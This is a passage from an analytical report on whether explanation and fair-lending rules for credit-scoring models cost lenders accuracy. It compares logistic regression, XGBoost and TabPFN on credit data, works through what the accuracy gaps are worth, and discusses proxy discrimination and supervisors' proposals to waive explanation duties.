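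State law now matters most for other kinds of credit. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student-loan company, for $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to set up testing and written controls for its models. No court ruled on the allegations.

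New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the trade group sued in September, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. The group also objects that lenders must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Lenders hold the data and the model, so it makes sense to ask them to search for alternatives. But no search can cover every possible model, so a workable rule would have to accept a thorough, documented search.

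### Whether explanations reveal discrimination

A readable model can still contain a proxy. Suppose a lender adds a term like Earnest's to the example formula, worth 0.06 log-odds for each percentage point of the college's default rate. Two applicants whose files otherwise give log-odds of −2.7 attended colleges with default rates of 2 and 12 percent. The first has an estimated risk of 7.0 percent and passes, while the second has an estimated risk of 12.1 percent and does not. A validator might well question the coefficient, but the formula doesn't show who attended which college, so the tester needs data on groups to measure the effect.

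With those data, a tester can easily trace the source of a gap in a readable model. If the average college default rate is 4 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B, the default-rate term adds 0.3 more log-odds to group B's average than to group A's. Removing the term might not close that part of the gap, because retraining could shift weight to correlated inputs. For a black-box model, the tester can average Shapley values by group in the same way, subject to the errors described earlier.

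The reasons in refusal notices are much less useful for detecting discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 550 of 1,000 in group B, and high card utilisation is the first reason for half of the refusals in each group. Someone who collected all 950 notices would see no difference between the groups in the reasons given. To detect any discrimination, a tester would need to compare the refusal rates and check whether a better model would have reduced the gap.

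Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a proxy. Suppose half of each group has a store card and half of each group pays bills by direct debit. Neither input alone reveals anything about the group. But if both are true or both are false for everyone in group B, and exactly one is true for everyone in group A, the two inputs together identify the group perfectly, and a boosted-tree model could learn to use them. Upstart's monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, but the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that the monitor's tests could not rule out proxies formed by variables acting together. Comparing the model's outcomes between groups would still show the gap that such a pair produced.

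## How much accuracy explanation costs

Lenders who object to explanation rules often argue that flexible models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, predict defaults better than scorecards do, but that nobody can explain them well enough to satisfy the rules. They conclude that a duty to explain pushes lenders towards less accurate models, so lenders lose money and some borrowers miss out on loans.

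Researchers have tested both factual claims, with mixed results. The conclusion also depends on what the rules require, which is less than the argument assumes.

### Accuracy gaps on credit data

Early comparisons gave lenders little reason to switch from logistic regression. In 2003 Baesens and colleagues tested a range of methods on eight credit datasets and found that neural networks did very well, but so did logistic regression. Lessmann and colleagues updated the exercise in 2015 with 41 methods, found that several clearly beat logistic regression, and recommended random forests as the benchmark for new methods.

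Two larger American tests compare logistic regression with XGBoost. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran 2025), a FinRegLab study, used the credit files of about 425,000 people who opened a new account between April 2018 and March 2019. It counted a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or had the debt written off within a year. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess 2021) used about 300,000 files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, and counted any default within two years. The table adds two smaller tests from earlier sections.

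| Test | Simpler model | AUC | Flexible model | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Cochran, new accounts of all kinds | Logistic regression on selected inputs | 0.865 | XGBoost | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| Blattner and colleagues, credit cards | Logistic regression on all 518 inputs | 0.863 | XGBoost | 0.867 | 0.005 |
| Alcarva, one digital lender | Logistic regression | 0.734 | Neural network | 0.792 | 0.058 |
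| Chen and colleagues, FICO's home-equity data | Additive model in ten groups | 0.806 | XGBoost | 0.800 | −0.006 |

Much of the variation comes from how hard the researchers worked on the simpler model. Chen's team was trying to show that a readable model could win. Zhao and Cochran narrowed down the inputs to their logistic regression but gave XGBoost nearly every input in the file, so part of their gap reflects extra information. Blattner and colleagues gave both models all 518 inputs and found a gap about a quarter as large. But nobody could read a formula with 518 coefficients, so their logistic regression isn't readable, even though it is a simple kind of model.

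Neither of the large tests includes an explainable boosting machine, which can fit curves and interactions between pairs of inputs and still give exact reasons for its predictions. The gap between logistic regression and XGBoost therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a lender would lose by requiring a readable model.

TabPFN, a newer kind of model, is now beating boosted trees. It is a transformer that its developers train in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past loans and a new applicant's record, and it predicts the outcome without first being fitted to that lender's data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program that was the strongest conventional model in the tests. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting default, and did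 better on six of seven datasets for predicting how much lenders lose after a borrower defaults.

If the two models were equally good, the chance of TabPFN-3 winning at least 13 of 14 comparisons would be less than one in a thousand. But the number of wins does not show how large the gaps were, which a lender needs to know to decide whether switching is worthwhile. TabPFN would also be harder to audit. Each prediction depends on the table of past loans, so to reproduce a refusal the lender would have to keep that table as well as the applicant's record and the model version.

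### New data or a new kind of model

When a lender replaces an old scorecard, it often changes both its data and its type of model. Zhao and Cochran separated the effects of the two changes by building models with and without bank-account data, which show income, spending and reserves that credit files mostly leave out.

| | Credit-bureau data only | With bank-account data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8653 | 0.8682 |
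| XGBoost | 0.8831 | 0.8854 |

Changing the model raised AUC by about 0.018, and adding the new data raised it by less than 0.003. Making both changes raised it by 0.020, close to the sum of the separate gains.

The sample was unfavourable to the new data. Everyone in it had a loan and a linked bank account, and only about 5,000 people had no credit score or at most two accounts on file, the group about whom a bank account reveals the most. Within the sample, the new data mattered more for people with no serious delinquency on record. Adding it to the logistic regression raised AUC by 0.013 in this group, more than half the gain from switching to XGBoost.

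The gain from a flexible model almost disappeared when Zhao and Cochran combined the bank-account data with a traditional credit score, which is already condensed, instead of the full bureau file. Logistic regression reached 0.870 and XGBoost 0.872. A small lender that buys a credit score could therefore add account data, keep a short formula and lose very little accuracy. Its formula would still depend on a score that someone else calculates, as with the external risk estimate in the FICO challenge.

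Blattner and colleagues, by contrast, found that about four-fifths of the gain in AUC came from using more of the credit file, and the rest from changing the type of model. A commercial credit score alone had an AUC of 0.843. Logistic regression on all 518 inputs reached 0.863, and XGBoost reached 0.867.

Both studies have limits. Two lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, supported Zhao and Cochran's work. The training and test loans came from different months of the same twelve-month period, so the results do not show how either model would perform in a recession. Zhao and Cochran warn that a carelessly built machine-learning model may deteriorate quickly when conditions change.

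### What a gap is worth

Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 would default, and it approves the 70,000 its model ranks as safest. If it uses a scorecard, 2,000 of the defaulters get a loan, compared with 1,850 if it uses a boosted-tree model. If the lender loses $6,000 on each default, the boosted-tree model saves it $900,000, or about $13 per loan.

We can convert this to AUC by assuming that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow two bell curves of the same width. The scorecard's AUC would be about 0.720 and the boosted-tree model's about 0.739. The 0.019 gap is close to the one Zhao and Cochran found. A gap the size of Blattner and colleagues' would be worth a little over $200,000.

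The savings depend heavily on the number of applicants. A lender with 5,000 applicants would save $45,000, hardly enough to pay someone to validate the new model, while a lender with five million would save $45 million.

It also depends on the cutoff. Zhao and Cochran simulated lenders that accept applicants with an estimated default risk of up to 3, 5 or 7 percent, and weighted the results to reflect people across the United States who took out new credit. The table's last column applies their rates to the 5,000 would-be defaulters in the example, at $6,000 each.

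| Highest risk accepted | Approved, logistic | Approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic | Defaulters approved, XGBoost | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% | $351,000 |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% | $945,000 |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% | $1,407,000 |

A lender with a high cutoff gains mainly by avoiding losses, while a cautious lender gains more from extra lending. At the 3 percent cutoff, XGBoost would approve about 2,540 more people who go on to repay. If each brought in $300 of profit, the lender would earn about $760,000 more, roughly twice what it saves on defaults.

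These calculations treat all good loans as equally profitable and all bad loans as equally costly. Zhao and Cochran point out that this can mislead. A card issuer that earns most of its money from people who carry a balance might do better with a model that separates risks well among near-prime borrowers, even if its overall AUC is lower.

### Which borrowers gain and lose

In the example, 150 fewer defaulters among the same 70,000 loans means that 150 more people who would repay get one. But two models usually disagree about far more applicants than that. Suppose each approves 4,000 people whom the other refuses, and 400 of those accepted only by the scorecard would default, compared with 250 of those accepted only by the boosted-tree model. If the lender switches from the scorecard to the boosted-tree model, 3,750 people who would repay gain a loan and 3,600 others who would also repay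 lose one. That is a serious loss for each of the 3,600, even though the overall result improves slightly.

Applicants who would have defaulted lose access to money when the better model rejects them, but they also avoid debt collectors and a damaged credit file. Zhao and Cochran count this as a benefit, but it may not be one for someone who needed the loan to keep a car and a job.

Zhao and Cochran's results also vary between groups. At the 3 percent cutoff, XGBoost raised approvals among people with a recent serious delinquency from 8.5 to 13.1 percent. Among people with a clean record, it hardly changed approvals but cut the share of defaulters approved from 48 to 41 percent. For people with incomes up to $51,000, XGBoost raised approvals from 40.3 to 43.0 percent, while adding bank-account data to the logistic regression lowered them to 38.5 percent. New data can reveal that an applicant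 is short of money, not only that they manage it carefully.

The bureau inferred the study's racial categories rather than getting them from applicants. The logistic regression was less accurate for Black and Hispanic consumers, with an AUC 0.025 lower than for white consumers. With XGBoost the difference fell to 0.014. The difference in approval rates at the 3 percent cutoff fell by a much smaller proportion, from 12.3 to 11.3 percentage points.

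In a study of mortgages that Zhao and Cochran summarise, Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning raised acceptance slightly for every group, and most for Black borrowers. But its estimates of default risk were more spread out, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to receive a much lower estimate. Differences in interest rates between groups therefore grew under risk-based pricing. Blattner and Nelson found that sparse and noisy credit files accounted for up to 70 percent of the differences in credit-score accuracy between groups, and that XGBoost could not make up for the missing information. Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, found that a machine-learning model rated young and low-income borrowers more favourably, and more accurately, than a commercial score did.

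### Whether the reasons get worse

FinRegLab's 2026 framework concludes that the problems of explaining and managing machine-learning models deserve careful attention but are "not insurmountable", and that many of them also arose with older models. The banks that helped to draft it want to use such models, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

The earlier tests by Blattner and Spiess give some independent support. On the look-alike test, the best tools' reasons did at least as well for the complex models as for the logistic regression, though the tools agreed less often about the complex models.

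Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They stress that explanations can be unfaithful, unstable or misleading, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether one is correct. They also point out that, under existing guidance, supervisors tell banks to examine high-risk models most closely and treat models that are hard to explain as higher risk, so explanation matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

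Scorecards can still be hard to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The example formula has only four inputs, but a commercial scorecard with 40 inputs, each split into several bands, exceeds that limit. A patient validator can still work through it line by line.

Zhao and Cochran report that most lenders combine limits on the model's structure with tools that explain its output afterward, rather than choosing between a readable model and an unexplained one. Banks often start with many inputs and keep far fewer, while some non-bank lenders keep thousands.

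### Checking a complex model through a simple description

Blattner and colleagues ask what a regulator should do if it can never fully understand a lender's model. They treat the problem as a game in which the lender builds the model and wants accurate predictions. The regulator also has other goals, such as smaller gaps between groups, and can see only a simple description of the model.

The regulator could allow only models that are simple enough to understand completely, or it could allow any model and set conditions on a description of it. In the second case, the regulator chooses a few inputs, say five, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's scores from them. It then tells the lender what the regression's coefficients have to be. The lender can do what it likes with everything the regression does not capture.

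Their main theorem says when the second policy is better for the regulator. Write *L* for the model the lender would prefer and *R* for the one the regulator would prefer. The regulator should allow complex models if

error in describing (*L* − *R*) with a few inputs < error in describing *R* with a few inputs

Suppose the regulator's only objection to the lender's boosted trees is that they penalise short credit histories too heavily. The regulator should then allow the trees and check how they treat credit history, because a disagreement about one input is easy to check, whereas no five-input formula could stand in for the whole model. But if the objectionable choices were spread across hundreds of small interactions, a check on five inputs would miss most of them, and a simple model might be safer.

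The theorem also implies that the regulator should choose inputs that reveal the disagreement, whereas many explanation tools are designed to choose inputs that best summarise the model.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on their credit-card files for the case of a regulator who wants more equal scores for minority and other applicants. The table shows the lender's best model under each policy. The approval gap is calculated as if the lender accepts anyone with at least an 85 percent chance of repaying. The last column gives the share of variation in repayment that each model explains, calculated from the study's squared errors.

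| Policy | Approval gap, percentage points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no conditions | 4.5 | 28% |
| Linear regression on five inputs only | 1.8 | 15% |
| Any model, conditions on the five inputs that best predict repayment | 0.9 | 21% |
| Any model, conditions on the five inputs that best predict group | 0.0 | 21% |

Complex models with conditions outperform the simple model on both measures. The fall from 28 to 21 percent results mostly from making scores more equal, since the regulator's own ideal boosted-tree model would explain only 17 percent.

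In a second test, Blattner and colleagues considered a regulator worried about a recession. They made the crude assumption that 50,000 people whom card issuers had refused would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. In the bad economy, the simple model approved 68 percent of eventual defaulters and the boosted trees with targeted conditions approved 63 percent. The boosted trees also did better in the good economy, approving 56 percent of eventual defaulters, compared with 63 percent for the simple model.

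This is good evidence against a rule that would allow only very small models. It is weaker evidence against readable models in general, because a linear regression on five inputs is easy to beat. The study's logistic regression on all 518 inputs came close to XGBoost, and the study did not test an additive model with curves. The result therefore does not refute Rudin's proposal, which would forbid a black box only where an equally accurate readable model exists.

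The method also requires the regulator to build its own preferred model to know which coefficients to demand. Federal regulators in the United States no longer recognise disparate impact under ECOA, so they would have no basis under that law for imposing the conditions in the table. Checking five coefficients does not give a refused applicant any reasons, so the lender would still have to produce those separately.

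### What the duty itself costs

The notice duties described in earlier sections require accurate or intelligible reasons, but they do not require a readable model. A lender can therefore usually meet them while giving up much less accuracy than it would by replacing a boosted-tree model with a scorecard.

The accuracy lost to monotonic constraints is the easiest to estimate. In Koklev's tests, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.2 percent on the consumer dataset. Zhao and Cochran left such constraints out, so their XGBoost model is slightly more accurate than one many banks would use. If constraints lowered its AUC by the same proportion, the drop would be 0.0018, a tenth of the model's gain over logistic regression. In the worked example, the lender would keep over $800,000 of its $900,000.

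Using fewer inputs may reduce accuracy. Zhao and Cochran found that removing the least predictive inputs generally made XGBoost worse on new data. Grouping related inputs when ranking the reasons for a decision leaves the model unchanged and so avoids this loss, but it gives applicants vaguer reasons.

Lenders whose models use raw transactions would lose the most under the duty. A lender that could not derive accurate reasons from the patterns a transformer finds would have to give up a gain like Nubank's 1.25 percent or achieve it another way.

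Lenders also pay for the staff and software that explanation requires, and these costs are no lower for lenders with fewer loans. A small lender may keep its scorecard because it cannot afford to validate any other model. In that case the rules do reduce accuracy, but ordinary prudence would too, since a lender shouldn't rely on a model it can't test.

### Waivers for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors should openly accept some trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, supervisors could require a bank to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose that supervisors could let a bank use a model that falls short of the explanation standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones.

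The waiver would require that the shortfall in explanation be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use is. The bank might have to test the model's stability frequently, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and install automatic cut-outs that stop the model in extreme situations. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to quickly stop using it.

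Supervisors could be stricter with complex models that set a bank's own capital requirement. They could restrict these models to certain types of loan or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement. Under the international Basel III rules, the floor will eventually be 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard formula. Suppose the standard formula gives $100 million and the bank's complex model gives $60 million. The ordinary floor would require $72.5 million. A stricter floor of 85 percent would require $85 million, so the bank would still benefit from its model, but an error in the model would do less damage.

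The evidence on credit data makes the performance condition hard to apply. XGBoost's advantage was 0.018 in one large American test and 0.005 in the other, and the result depended on which model it was compared with. A bank could make almost any black box look significantly better by comparing it with a neglected scorecard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves mention the view of Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better.

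### The dispute over trading explanation for accuracy

Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, argues that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should be left to decide how best to use new technology. Zhao and Cochran provide some support for this argument. They estimate that machine learning could increase approvals by nearly 4 percent at cutoffs typical of mainstream lenders. Applied to US lending in 2023, that would mean about two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages.

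This case is most persuasive when it considers refused applicants. Lenders give explanations only to the people they refuse, while accuracy affects who those people are. At the 3 percent cutoff, a lender that kept its logistic regression would refuse about 2,540 people per 100,000 who would have repaid and whom XGBoost would have accepted. Even if the lender sent each of them an accurate list of reasons, most would rather have had the loan. If stricter explanation standards keep lenders on old models, these people will be refused without knowing that a newer model would have accepted them.

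The best argument against weakening explanations to gain accuracy is that accuracy tests assume the credit file is correct. Suppose the lender in the worked example refuses 30,000 people, and mistakes in the file caused 2 percent of those refusals, or 600. If specific reasons for refusal led a quarter of those 600 people to find and correct the mistake, 150 more creditworthy people would get a loan, as many as the better model adds. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But a benchmark would miss the benefit, because the test data contain the same mistakes. A lender that weakened its explanations to gain 0.019 of AUC could make more mistakes about real people.

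The two sides also disagree about who should carry the risk. The lender receives the $900,000 and may or may not pass it on through lower rates, while the applicant loses the means to challenge a decision. Expanded credit can also cost borrowers more, as the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues suggests.

Both arguments are compatible with letting lenders use complex models, and the benchmarks support that more clearly than they support giving applicants weaker reasons for decisions. A waiver could sensibly relax how much a bank's validators must understand about a model's inner workings, if the bank shows that the model outperforms a carefully built readable one on the same inputs and on loans made later. US supervisors could not waive the requirement to give applicants reasons, because a statute imposes it.
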